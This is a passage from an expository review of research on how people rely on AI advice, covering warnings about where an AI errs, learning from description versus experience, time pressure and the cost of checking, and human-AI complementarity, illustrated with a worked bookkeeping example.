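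Errors on simple diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than errors on complex ones, although in earlier experiments people had judged a model less accurate when it failed at something easy. One exception was among people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI. In this group, those who had seen five failures on simple diagrams bid significantly less than those who had seen five on complex ones, but the researchers had not planned this comparison.

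The other exception appeared in a questionnaire that participants filled in before and after the experiment, with statements such as "Using AI increases my productivity". Failures on simple diagrams lowered agreement slightly more than failures on complex ones (*p* = 0.036). These statements are about AI in general, so disappointment with one diagram tool seems to have lowered some participants' opinion of other AI, though not enough to change what they would pay for the tool itself.

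### Explanations that restore trust

Learning about an AI's errors can also make people trust it too little. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) had people look at slides of terrain and decide whether a camouflaged soldier was present. An automated aid gave its own answer. People trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even if it was reliable, unless they had been told why it might err. That explanation increased both their trust in the aid and their reliance on it.

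An explanation could do this by limiting the doubt an error causes. If the bookkeeper learns that the software gets mixed receipts wrong because it assigns a whole receipt to one category, she can see that a receipt for fuel alone shouldn't cause the same error. Without the explanation, each error might be a sign of a worse problem. The researchers who tested behavior descriptions with hotel reviews and birds similarly proposed that people follow an AI more in cases they haven't been warned about, but their evidence was weak.

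However, the explanation at Fort Sill also raised trust and reliance when the aid's performance did not justify them. Knowing why a machine errs does not make it err less often, and an error that people understand may seem less serious than it is. The same explanation could lead the bookkeeper to think the software's problem is under control and check fewer mixed receipts than before. It would then lower *f* and *r* together. The explanation needs to come with a figure for how often the software is wrong on mixed receipts, or she may take it as an excuse.

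Whether a warning does harm also depends on how people behaved before they got it. Suppose the bookkeeper already distrusted the software a little and overrode it at random on a fifth of all receipts, mixed or not, so that *r* and *f* were both 0.2 and her accuracy was 81.2%. A warning that raises *r* to 0.5 and leaves *f* unchanged increases her accuracy to 83%. If the warning also reassures her about ordinary receipts and *f* falls to 0.1, her accuracy rises to 85%. Both warnings would look successful in an experiment that compared her only with her former self, although after the first she would still do better by always following the software.

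## Being told about errors compared with experiencing them

A bookkeeper may read an accurate warning about a rare software error, then watch the software handle hundreds of receipts over several weeks without seeing that error. In studies of gambles, psychologists found that people treat rare events differently when they read the odds than when they learn them from outcomes, a difference known as the *description-experience gap*.

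### The same gambles, described or sampled

In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave 100 students in Haifa choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the payoffs and probabilities on a screen. The others saw two unmarked buttons, and each press drew a random outcome from the gamble behind that button. They could press as often as they liked at no cost before choosing one gamble to play for real money. Each student faced three of the six pairs below. Option A has the slightly higher average payoff in each pair.

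| Option A | Option B | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Certain win of 3 | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 44% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 10% chance of losing 32 | 64% | 28% |
| Certain loss of 3 | 80% chance of losing 4 | 28% | 56% |
| 10% chance of winning 32 | Certain win of 3 | 48% | 20% |
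| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | 64% | 12% |

The two groups differed by 36 percentage points on average, and the difference was significant for every pair except the second. Students who read the odds chose as if the rare outcome were more likely than it was, while those who sampled chose as if it were less likely.

The third pair most resembles a decision about whether to rely on an AI. Suppose checking a receipt always takes the bookkeeper 3 minutes. Accepting the software's proposal usually takes her no time, but one time in ten she has to spend 32 minutes fixing an error. Checking then takes slightly less time on average (3 minutes against 3.2). When students chose between losses with these numbers, 64% of those who read the odds took the certain loss, compared with only 28% of those who sampled.

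Students who sampled typically drew only 15 times, or about seven times per button, and 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability would suggest. In the third pair, all 12 students who had seen the big loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13. Later draws also mattered more than earlier ones. The average payoffs in the second half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. A rare outcome is seldom among the most recent draws, so giving those draws more weight further reduces its influence.

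### How much of the gap small samples explain

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar objected in 2006 that the difference might have a statistical cause. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) summarises their argument that people with small samples tend to see rare events less often than the true odds imply. On this view, a user who has never seen the software fail may be weighing her evidence correctly but have too little of it.

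*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. The average gap between choices based on description and choices based on experience was 9.7 percentage points, much smaller than in the first experiment. The largest cause was small samples. When people decided for themselves how much to sample, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of their choices.

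A gap remained even when people had seen the rare outcome about as often as its true probability predicted. Wulff and colleagues looked at choices where the observed frequencies were within 10% of the true ones, and found a gap in five of the six problems that had enough data. In experiments by other researchers that reduced or removed sampling error, for example by requiring 100 draws, the gap averaged 14.8 points.

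That figure is larger than the overall average of 9.7, but the two averages come from different mixtures of gambles. The gap was about 20 points when one option was safe. When both were risky, it nearly disappeared on one measure and shrank a lot on another. Safe options appeared in 84% of the choices in experiments that fixed the number of draws, but in only 27% of the choices in experiments where people sampled freely. So subtracting one average from the other would not show how much of the gap is due to small samples.

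Whether the alternative is safe or risky may also matter for AI advice. A bookkeeper who can look up the right answer chooses between risking an error and spending a known amount of effort, so being told about the software's errors could affect her choice very differently from experiencing them. If her only alternative is her own uncertain judgement, both options are risky, and how she learned about the errors may matter less.

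### Forty receipts without an error

Suppose the software also gets half of foreign-currency receipts wrong, and these make up 5% of the total. The bookkeeper has read an accurate warning about them. These errors affect 2.5% of her receipts (0.05 × 0.5), the same probability as the rare prize in the last pair of gambles. About two-thirds of the students who sampled that gamble saw only zeros.

If receipts arrive at random and she finds out about every error, her chance of seeing no such error in 40 receipts is:

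(1 − 0.025)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.36

More than one user in three would therefore see no errors that confirm the warning. About 13% would have no foreign receipts (0.95⁴⁰). Another 23% would have at least one, but the software would get them all right, which could make the warning look false. A user would need 119 receipts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

Mixed receipts, by contrast, make up 20% of the total, and the software gets 60% of them wrong, so the chance of seeing no error on them in 40 receipts is below 1%. A user would soon discover that region without a warning. She most needs a description of the rare regions, where her own experience is least likely to confirm the description.

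Forty receipts without an error on a foreign one are only weak evidence against the warning. Suppose she is 90% sure that it is true, and thinks that otherwise the software never errs on foreign receipts. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating beliefs, she should afterwards be about 77% sure:

(0.9 × 0.363) ÷ (0.9 × 0.363 + 0.1 × 1) ≈ 0.77

If checking foreign receipts was worthwhile before, it probably still is. But if she behaves like the students who sampled, she may stop.

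### Warnings that arrive after safe experience

Users of AI usually have both a description of its errors and some experience of using it, and they may get them in either order. By Bayes' theorem, the order should make no difference. Barron, Leider and Stack (2008), in *The effect of safe experience on a warnings' impact*, tested whether the order matters.

Participants chose 100 times between a button that always paid 10 cents and one that paid 13 cents but carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $15. Half of the participants read a warning about this loss before they began. The rest read it after 50 choices, along with a statement that it had been true from the start. The researchers compared how often the two groups pressed the risky button in the last 50 choices, when everyone had read the warning.

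In the first experiment, people with the late warning pressed the risky button 19 percentage points more often, although the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. They had also seen more of the risky button's good outcomes, because they had pressed it more. In the second experiment, the screen showed what both buttons would have paid each time, so everyone saw the same outcomes. People with the early warning pressed the risky button on 53% of their last 50 choices, and those with the late warning on 80%.

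The researchers had left out the few participants who saw the $15 loss, which might have biased the comparison. In a third experiment, they hid any losses until the end, so they could include everyone. The figures were 46% and 71%.

Barron and colleagues found two reasons for the difference. They estimated that most of it arose because people gave a warning more weight when it was the first thing they learned. People also tended to repeat their earlier choices, an influence that was strong just after the late warning but soon faded.

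The risky button paid about 11.5 cents on average, even allowing for the loss, so pressing it every time would have maximised average earnings. The people who took more risks were therefore not necessarily choosing badly. The experiments show that the timing of a warning changes its influence, but not that more influence is always better.

A similar pattern appeared with cisapride, a stomach drug that received a prominent safety warning in the United States in 1995. Barron and colleagues cite data showing that use fell by 17% among first-time users but rose by 2% among repeat users. These groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they needed the drug. Conzola's *Effects of Advertising on Product Risk Perception and Warning Effectiveness* describes a more general "familiarity effect", in which people who know a product well are less likely to notice, read, remember or follow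 warnings about it.

AI developers often learn where a system fails only after people have started using it. If the same pattern holds for AI, a notice that bookkeeping software makes errors on foreign receipts will influence a new bookkeeper more than a bookkeeper who has used the software for a year without noticing a problem.

### An accuracy figure and a record of results

Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied what happens when people read one accuracy figure for an AI and then see another for its recent work. Participants predicted whether people at a speed-dating event would want to see their dates again, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their own.

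In the first experiment, 1,994 people either read that the AI had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of earlier cases, or read no figure. Everyone received the same AI predictions. After 20 cases, participants saw their own accuracy and the AI's, which was always 80%, and then went through another 20 cases.

People followed the AI more when they had read that its accuracy was high. The stated accuracy explained about 6% of the variation in how often they switched to the AI's answer before the feedback screen and about 1.4% afterwards, when its effect was still significant.

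A second experiment used a stated accuracy of 60% or 90% and varied the AI's results on the first 20 cases. When the AI was right on only 55% of them, the stated figure no longer made a significant difference. This was a reasonable response to the evidence, because an AI that was really 90% accurate on such cases would do this badly less than once in 10,000 sessions.

Even when the AI had been right on all 20 cases, people who had read "60%" followed it less than people who had read "90%", so the unfavourable description kept some of its influence. This may be partly because participants saw the figure again with every prediction, whereas the bookkeeper may have read her warning only once.

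In a third experiment, with 1,042 people, both the stated and the observed accuracy affected how much people followed the AI. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, report that both kinds of accuracy generally influenced people more than the AI's confidence in its predictions did, especially once people had observed its performance.

These experiments differ from the bookkeeper's situation in two ways. First, participants never learned whether the AI had been right on a particular case. They saw only a percentage after 20 cases, so even the "observed" accuracy was a description. Second, both figures described the AI's overall accuracy rather than its accuracy in a failure region. If the AI gets nine of 20 cases wrong, a user has strong reason to doubt a claim of 90% accuracy. But 20 cases reveal little about the foreign receipts, because a user who sees 20 receipts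 has a 60% chance of seeing no error on a foreign one.

Helping people understand an AI's stated accuracy may not be enough to change how they rely on it. In *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) found that familiar analogies could make an AI's accuracy easier to understand, but better understanding did not necessarily improve reliance or team performance.

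A direct test of the description-experience gap with AI advice would tell one group where the AI fails and let another group discover this case by case, with the same error rate for both. Neither Yin and colleagues nor Anthis and colleagues made this comparison. In the diagram experiment, every participant watched the AI's ten attempts and then saw a summary of the results. The two experiments therefore cannot show whether the gap found with gambles also occurs with AI advice.

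### Meeting failures in training

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey came closer to such a comparison in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008). They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system in which an automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do. The operators could look up further information to check each diagnosis. Some were only told that the aid could fail, while others also saw it fail during training.

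The operators who had experienced failures during training checked the aid's later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not always thoroughly enough. Those who followed a wrong recommendation tended to have checked little. The experiment was small, and the training may have helped by giving people practice in spotting wrong diagnoses as well as by making failure feel more likely. But the result suggests that experiencing failures can make people act on a possibility they already know about.

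A long period without failures may weaken the effect of being told about a system's limits. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Trent Victor and colleagues, 2018) reports three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car. After about 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to supervise it did not prevent 21 of 76 drivers (28%) from crashing while looking straight at the object.

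These drivers saw the danger, but the researchers concluded that they had not understood they needed to act, because they expected the car to deal with the object. The crash rate alone cannot show how much the faultless half-hour contributed to this expectation, since some drivers might have made the same mistake in the first minute. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that someone who knows a system's limits and is paying attention will step in when necessary.

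### When experience misleads

Developers should not simply let users learn from experience, because an unlucky start can put someone off a good tool. Dzindolet and colleagues found that people distrusted a reliable aid after seeing it make errors. People who then avoid the aid may never see the successes that would change their minds. Psychologists call this the *hot stove effect*, after a cat that burns itself once and never sits on a stove again, even a cold one.

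Someone who keeps using the AI may still learn little if she seldom finds out when it was wrong. The earlier figure of 36% assumed that the bookkeeper discovers every error. If she discovers only a quarter of them, the chance that she gets through 40 receipts without noticing an error on a foreign one rises to about 78%. Her confidence in the AI may then grow partly because nobody has checked its work.

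Without such feedback, people look for other signs of quality. Zhuoran Lu and Ming Yin, in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (2021), found that people who had no information about an AI's performance relied on it more when it agreed with them on cases they felt sure about. Showing people the AI's overall performance changed how this agreement affected their reliance. Judging an AI by agreement can be sensible if people are usually right when they feel sure, but a bookkeeper who confidently makes the same mistake as the software will take their agreement as a reason to trust it.

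Experience also goes out of date when the software is updated. At 40 receipts a month, the bookkeeper needs about three months for a 95% chance of seeing one error on a foreign receipt. If the developer updates the software every two months, the bookkeeper may never learn where the current version fails. The old warning may also be wrong after an update, but the developer can test the new version on hundreds of foreign receipts and issue a new warning immediately.

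Practice on selected cases could avoid some of these problems. If the bookkeeper practiced on five foreign receipts and had the correct answers, she would have a 97% chance of seeing the software make at least one mistake. In her normal work, she would have to process about 100 receipts to come across five foreign ones. The practice should come before she has seen the software apparently succeed many times, and again after an update that changes where it errs. She would also need to know how rare foreign receipts are, so that she does not take the practice cases as typical.

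## Cognitive load, time pressure and the cost of checking

A bookkeeper may know that the software is often wrong on mixed receipts, be able to recognize them, and still accept what it proposes for one of them. She may not have that rule in mind because she is trying to remember several others. She may be too rushed to look at the receipt properly, or she may have decided that checking isn't worth the effort.

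These causes call for different remedies: fewer rules, more time, or higher stakes for the user. But the causes are hard to separate in an experiment, because extra time also makes checking easier, and higher stakes also make people try harder to remember the rules.

### Too many rules to keep in mind

The 2023 lessons by Mozannar and colleagues covered seven to ten regions, depending on the task. The researchers did not vary the number people had to learn, so nobody knows whether people would have done better with three. Of the experiments described so far, only the assembly-line game compared different numbers of rules. Its players had to discover the rules themselves, so its results are evidence about learning rules rather than keeping them in mind.

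A longer list also creates more chances for false alarms. Suppose each rule wrongly seems to fit 2% of ordinary receipts, and these mistakes are independent. With one rule, the bookkeeper's false-alarm rate, *f*, is 2%. With ten, it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, which would lower team accuracy by 3.7 points in the earlier model. Each added rule therefore has to cover enough errors to make up for the false alarms it brings.

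The AI's answer may make a rule harder to remember. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis cues*, argue that people judge a case by comparing the possible answers they have in mind, and that they can keep only a few in mind when they are busy or short of time. If the software proposes a full deduction before the bookkeeper has thought of a partial one, she may look only for reasons to deduct in full. On this account, this can happen even if she doesn't trust the software too much, because she may have no other answer to compare with its proposal. The article is theoretical and has no new data, but it makes the testable prediction that an AI's answer can change how much people rely on it without changing how much they say they trust it.

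### Too little time to look

People in a hurry may skip the information they need to recognize a task where the AI tends to err. In the chatbot experiment by Liu and colleagues, the time limits were so tight that people needed the chatbot's help to finish. Those who overrelied on it tended to skip reading the task at the start, while the others tended to read it carefully. This is only a correlation, and carelessness might explain both the skipped reading and the overreliance.

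In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) varied the time available. They asked 28 people who work in pathology, nearly all pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Participants did this once alone and again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Each time, a ten-second countdown ran on half of the images. The AI was a real system, very accurate on about half of the images and often far off on the rest.

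| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Reliance on the AI (0 = ignored, 1 = adopted) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct first judgements overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

A judgement counted as correct if it put the image on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for DNA testing. The countdown did not make people abandon correct judgements more often, but it significantly raised their reliance on the AI (*p* = 0.017). Rosbach and colleagues also conclude that the countdown made the overturned judgements worse. This is uncertain, because an 8.4-point gap between two sets of 19 errors that vary so much could easily be due to chance.

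The rise in reliance could also be due to hurried estimates varying more from one occasion to the next, because the measure of reliance counts any change in a person's estimate, even one away from the AI's. The researchers divided the change in a person's estimate by the sum of that change and her final distance from the AI's estimate. Someone who goes from 30% to 20% when the AI's estimate is 50% scores 0.25, although she moved away from the advice. A second analysis that accounted for direction gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.41 without the countdown and 0.48 with it, but the researchers did not report whether this difference was significant.

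Two earlier reports from this project do not add independent evidence. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) describes the same experiment, with reliance scores of 0.49 and 0.55. It also points out that real pathologists feel pressure from the number of samples waiting, not from a countdown on each one. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) used the same task, apparently with the same 28 people. It found that people followed the AI more when the AI agreed with their own mistaken estimate. The countdown seemed to weaken this tendency, so time pressure does not necessarily strengthen every bias.

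Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, created time pressure with a queue of tasks. In their main experiment, 316 people had 20 minutes to prescribe medicines to as many sick aliens as they could, using written rules that differed for each alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half of the participants saw two timers, one for the whole session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien.

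Among people who saw the AI's recommendation from the start, the clocks cut the average time per alien from 76 to 41 seconds. Overreliance, which here included accepting the second-best medicine, rose from 41% to 59% (*p* = 0.008). But the accuracy score, which gave half a point for a second-best medicine, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74.

At these speeds, someone working for 20 minutes would treat about 16 aliens and score 12 points without the clocks, or treat 29 and score 22 with them. Judged by total score, following the AI more was a good decision. But the points lost to poor prescriptions would also double, from about 4 to 8. A hospital might accept that loss if patients would otherwise go untreated, but not if they could safely wait.

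These participants could gain by following the AI quickly, because that left time for more aliens. The pathologists could not save time on one image to use on another, so if their reliance really rose, limited attention is a more likely reason than a deliberate trade-off. Neither group had learned where the AI tended to fail, so the experiments show how time pressure may affect reliance in general, but not whether it stops people from using such knowledge.

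People may also keep the habits they form under time pressure after the pressure ends. In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people worked through four five-minute shifts, with a clock on every other shift. Overreliance on recommendations shown from the start did not rise significantly in the timed shifts (*p* = 0.13), possibly because people who had worked a timed shift continued in much the same way once the clock was removed. A bookkeeper who stops checking mixed receipts during the rush before a tax deadline may not start again afterwards.

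Time pressure can also reduce reliance. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Cao and colleagues in which people answered first and then saw the AI's advice. Giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on the advice less, presumably because changing an answer also takes time. People short of time may keep whichever answer they started from, whether it was their own or the AI's.

### When a check is worth making

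Suppose the bookkeeper has both the rule and the receipt in front of her. Whether she should check the software's proposal depends on four quantities: the chance that it is wrong (*p*), the chance that checking would correct the error (*d*), the loss from an uncorrected error (*L*) and the cost of checking (*C*). If checking never turns a right answer into a wrong one, she should check when:

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

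The left side is the expected loss that a check avoids. A failure region matters because *p* is higher there.

Suppose a check takes her four minutes, worth $2 at $30 an hour, and corrects 80% of errors. An uncorrected error costs her client an average of $15 in overpaid tax or penalties, but it costs her an average of only $3, because she seldom hears of it and so seldom has to redo the work. The software's error rates are the same as before, and all the numbers are invented.

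| What she knows about the receipt | Chance of an error | Loss avoided for the client | Loss avoided for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the software's average | 16% | $1.92 | $0.38 |
| It is ordinary | 5% | $0.60 | $0.12 |
| It is mixed | 60% | $7.20 | $1.44 |

If she knew only the average, a $2 check would not be worth making even for the client's sake. Knowing the failure region changes this, because a check on a mixed receipt saves the client $7.20. But it saves her only $1.44, which is 56 cents less than the check costs her, so she is right to skip it if she considers only her own costs. Skipping the check on 200 mixed receipts saves her $400 worth of time but adds $288 in rework, and her client loses $1,440.

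Teaching her more about mixed receipts would not help, since she already knows the error rate and has used it correctly. The client could solve the problem by paying her a dollar for each mixed receipt she checks, which would leave them both better off.

The calculation so far leaves out the cost of finding the mixed receipts. If she has to spend *s* looking at every receipt, and the region makes up a share *q* of them, she looks through 1/*q* receipts on average to find one from the region. The condition becomes:

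*p* × *d* × *L* > *C* + *s*/*q*

Suppose each look takes 20 seconds and costs about 17 cents. Finding one mixed receipt then costs 83 cents on average, because one receipt in five is mixed. But if a region made up only 1% of receipts, finding each case would cost almost $17, more than the error costs the client. Ignoring an accurate warning about a rare region can therefore be sensible, unless one look is enough to apply several rules or the errors are very expensive. A notice on the receipt would remove the cost of searching, though people may stop reading notices that appear too often.

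Under time pressure, each check takes minutes away from other work. If the bookkeeper has forty receipts left and twenty minutes to spare, she can check five. Checking five receipts picked at random would save the client $9.60 on average, while checking five mixed receipts would save $36. Knowing the failure region helps her choose which receipts to check in the time she has.

In 2022, Charvi Rastogi and colleagues ran experiments in which people predicted students' performance with an AI's help. According to Swaroop and colleagues, people with more time moved further from the AI's recommendation and closer to what their own knowledge suggested. Rastogi and colleagues proposed giving people more time on cases where the AI was less confident. A developer could also give people more time on cases in a known failure region, which would help when the AI is confident but wrong.

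### Whether people respond to the cost

The inequality describes what a person should do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people's behavior roughly matches it. Across five studies, 731 participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time, close to people's accuracy without it.

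When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they overrelied on it more in medium-sized mazes than in small ones, as one would expect if the larger mazes took more effort to check. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so they could check the answer by following the line. Showing the route made no clear difference to overreliance on small and medium mazes, but reduced it on the largest mazes, which were the hardest to solve alone.

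The form of the explanation also affected overreliance. People who got the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace themselves, overrelied more than those who saw the line. In another version, the line turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Fifteen people who each saw about three wrong answers are too few to show that overreliance disappears, but the result fits the other studies, in which people were more likely to catch an error when it took less work to see.

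In another study, 114 participants each solved some large mazes for a bonus of 1 cent per correct answer and others for 50 cents. They overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was higher.

By a rough calculation, accepting the AI's answer was reasonable when the bonus was 1 cent. The AI was wrong on about a quarter of these mazes, so a check that always found the right exit would earn an extra quarter of a cent on average, or 12.5 cents at the higher bonus. If participants valued their time at the usual pay of $4 for 20 minutes, the small bonus justified less than a second of checking and the large one about 38 seconds. Crowdworkers in other experiments may also overrely on AI partly because their pay gives them little reason to check.

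Vasconcelos and colleagues call reliance on an AI a strategic choice, although they allow that people may weigh the effort of checking without being aware of it. Their results do not show that anyone deliberately calculated whether checking was worthwhile. A higher bonus could also make people more attentive in general, not just more willing to check.

The maze studies do not show how people use knowledge of where an AI errs, because the researchers deliberately spread the AI's errors over short, medium and long routes so that participants would not notice a pattern. Researchers could next tell participants that the AI often fails on long routes, and then vary the bonus. If participants ignored the warning for 1 cent but used it for 50, ignorance would not explain why they ignored it for 1 cent.

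### Lawyers who did not check their citations

Some lawyers who filed court documents with citations invented by a chatbot did not know that it could invent them, so not all of these filings are examples of people failing to act on what they knew. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the New York case that made the problem famous in 2023, the lawyer who had used ChatGPT told the court he had not realised that it could make up cases. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine.

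*Johnson v. Dunn*, a 2025 federal case in Alabama, is a better example. A lawyer at a large firm added citations from ChatGPT to two motions, but the cited cases did not exist. The firm had a policy on AI and had warned its lawyers about this danger. The lawyer said he had not verified the citations in his haste to file the motions. The judge reprimanded him and two colleagues, removed them from the case and referred the matter to the state bar. She did not sanction the firm, because it had taken reasonable steps to prevent the mistake.

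His explanation points to limited attention, though people who have to account for a mistake may prefer blaming haste to admitting they thought checking wasn't worth the trouble. He may also not have thought of the warning when he asked for the citations.

Deliberately not checking would have been a poor choice even for a selfish lawyer. If looking up a case takes five minutes, it costs $25 at $300 an hour. With a fine of $5,000, as in *Mata*, checking is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that the citation is invented and the court notices. Damage to the lawyer's reputation would lower that threshold. So a lawyer who skips the check to save money must think that such errors are very rare or that nobody will find them. If he is wrong, the client may lose a good argument, and the court and the opposing lawyers spend hours looking for cases that do not exist.

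The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions worldwide that deal with AI-invented material. It had passed 500 cases by the end of 2025. The problem therefore continued after the publicity about *Mata*, but we can't tell from the database how often lawyers fail to check, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Five hundred cases would be 1% of 50,000 such filings, or 0.01% of five million. The database also leaves out invented citations that lawyers caught before filing and those that no court noticed. Its growth could mean that more people use AI, that judges have become better at spotting invented cases, or that lawyers have become more careless.

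We also can't tell from the count how many of these people knew about the danger. Many of the cases involve people who represented themselves and may never have been warned. To learn whether warnings work, a researcher could take a sample of lawyers who use chatbots, record who had received a warning, and measure how many of their citations each lawyer looked up before filing.

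## When the person is also weak where the AI fails

A bookkeeper may know that the software is often wrong on mixed receipts, spot one, and have time to deal with it. She may still be right to accept the software's proposal, because she would do no better herself. She should set the AI aside in a failure region only if she has a more accurate alternative there. Mozannar and colleagues used this comparison to choose what to teach. For each case, they compared the loss from the person's own answer with the loss from the AI's, and counted the AI as the better choice only where the person's loss was larger. Lessons based only on the AI's errors could lead people to abandon it on cases where they do even worse.

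In the first version of the example, the bookkeeper was right on 70% of mixed receipts and the software on 40%. Suppose the tax rules for mixed purchases are hard and she gets only 45% of these receipts right. If she judges mixed receipts herself and follows the software on the rest, team accuracy is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 85%, down from 90%. If she gets only 35% right, it falls to 83%, and she would do better to follow the software on every receipt, which gives 84%, even though she knows it often fails on mixed ones.

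Even at 45%, she has almost no room for mistakes:

Team accuracy = 0.84 + 0.01*r* − 0.20*f*

If she recognises every mixed receipt, she can wrongly doubt at most 5% of the ordinary ones before she loses more than she gains. That limit was 30% when she was right on 70% of mixed receipts. An experimenter who sees no change in reliance after a lesson therefore needs to know how accurate people are in the region where the AI fails before calling the lesson a failure. This is partly why the flat exam scores from the 2023 experiment are hard to interpret.

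### Half right with four options, one-fifth right with two

On a question with four options, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so an AI that is right 50% of the time does better than chance. It also does better than a person who is right 40% of the time. If she rejects its answer, she still has to choose among the other three options, and if she picks one at random, she will be right about 17% of the time (0.5 ÷ 3).

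Suppose an AI is right with probability *a* on a question with *k* options, and its errors give no clue to the right answer. Rejecting its answer and guessing among the rest succeeds with probability (1 − *a*) ÷ (*k* − 1), which is higher than *a* only when *a* is below 1/*k*. So a person with no knowledge of her own should follow the AI on a four-option question unless it is less than 25% accurate. On a yes-or-no question, she should choose the opposite answer if the AI's accuracy is below 50%.

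The hotel-review task in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* was a yes-or-no question of this kind. Someone who reversed the AI's answers on the flagged reviews and followed it on the rest would have got 26 of the 30 right on average (19 + 3 + 4), or 87%, compared with 73% for always following it. Yet participants' accuracy on the flagged reviews did not improve significantly.

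Most people probably did not reverse the AI's answers. If everyone had, the change would have been easy to see even with so few participants, so the small number of participants does not fully explain the result.

Participants may have had little reason to work out what the accuracy figures meant, because they earned a flat $2 with no bonus for correct answers. They had also been told at the start that the AI was 90% accurate, so "20% accurate" may have seemed odd. Or they may have taken the low figure as a reason to ignore the AI and judge for themselves, although their own judgment on this task was little better than guessing. If so, a notice that the opposite answer is right 80% of the time might have helped them more, but nobody in this experiment saw one.

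The reversal case is mainly useful as a test of how people reason, because a developer who knows that a yes-or-no system is right only 20% of the time on some group of cases could program it to give the other answer. With more than two options, a user also needs to know which ones the AI tends to confuse. The descriptions in the bird task told participants how often the AI mixed up two species, which in effect reduced ten options to two.

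### People and AI with different strengths

*Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes the hope behind much of this research, that people and AI make different errors and so can do better together than either does alone. This requires people to notice where the AI is good and they are not.

Zhang, Lee and Carter (2022), in *You Complete Me*, found that within a single task, people relied on an AI more and performed better as its skills filled more of the gaps in their own. Participants identified shapes with an AI whose skills ranged from the same as theirs to exactly the ones they lacked. They guessed, saw the AI's guess, gave a final answer and then learned whether it was right. According to *Human-AI Teams and Complementary Expertise*, a summary of the project, their trust did not always rise with their reliance.

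The feedback may have been essential. Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) gave none in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*. They showed 300 people either shapes or animals, some familiar (a circle, a cat) and some not (an invented shape, a markhor), and asked whether the AI had named them correctly. Participants could tell the AI was wrong when it called an octopus a snake, but they couldn't check its answers on unfamiliar animals. When the AI began to fail on familiar items, they also agreed with it less on the unfamiliar ones.

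This is a reasonable guess when an AI's accuracy on one kind of case predicts its accuracy on the other. When it does not, people will stop relying on an AI for the cases where they need its help, or keep following one that is accurate only on cases they could handle themselves.

Even after training rounds with feedback, people may override an AI that does better than they would. In the crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues, participants handed the AI fewer hard-crop predictions when it made errors on them, although it still outperformed almost all participants.

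The broadest evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures effects with Hedges' *g*, which is a difference in performance divided by the spread of the scores.

| Comparison | Average effect (*g*) |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
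| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where the person alone beat the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat the person | −0.54 |

AI helped people on average, but people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The loss came from tasks where the AI was stronger than people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the experiment on behavior descriptions. On hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%. The combined scores appear to be those of participants who had the descriptions, so on hotel reviews, where people were the weaker judges, knowing where the AI fails did not stop them from scoring below it.

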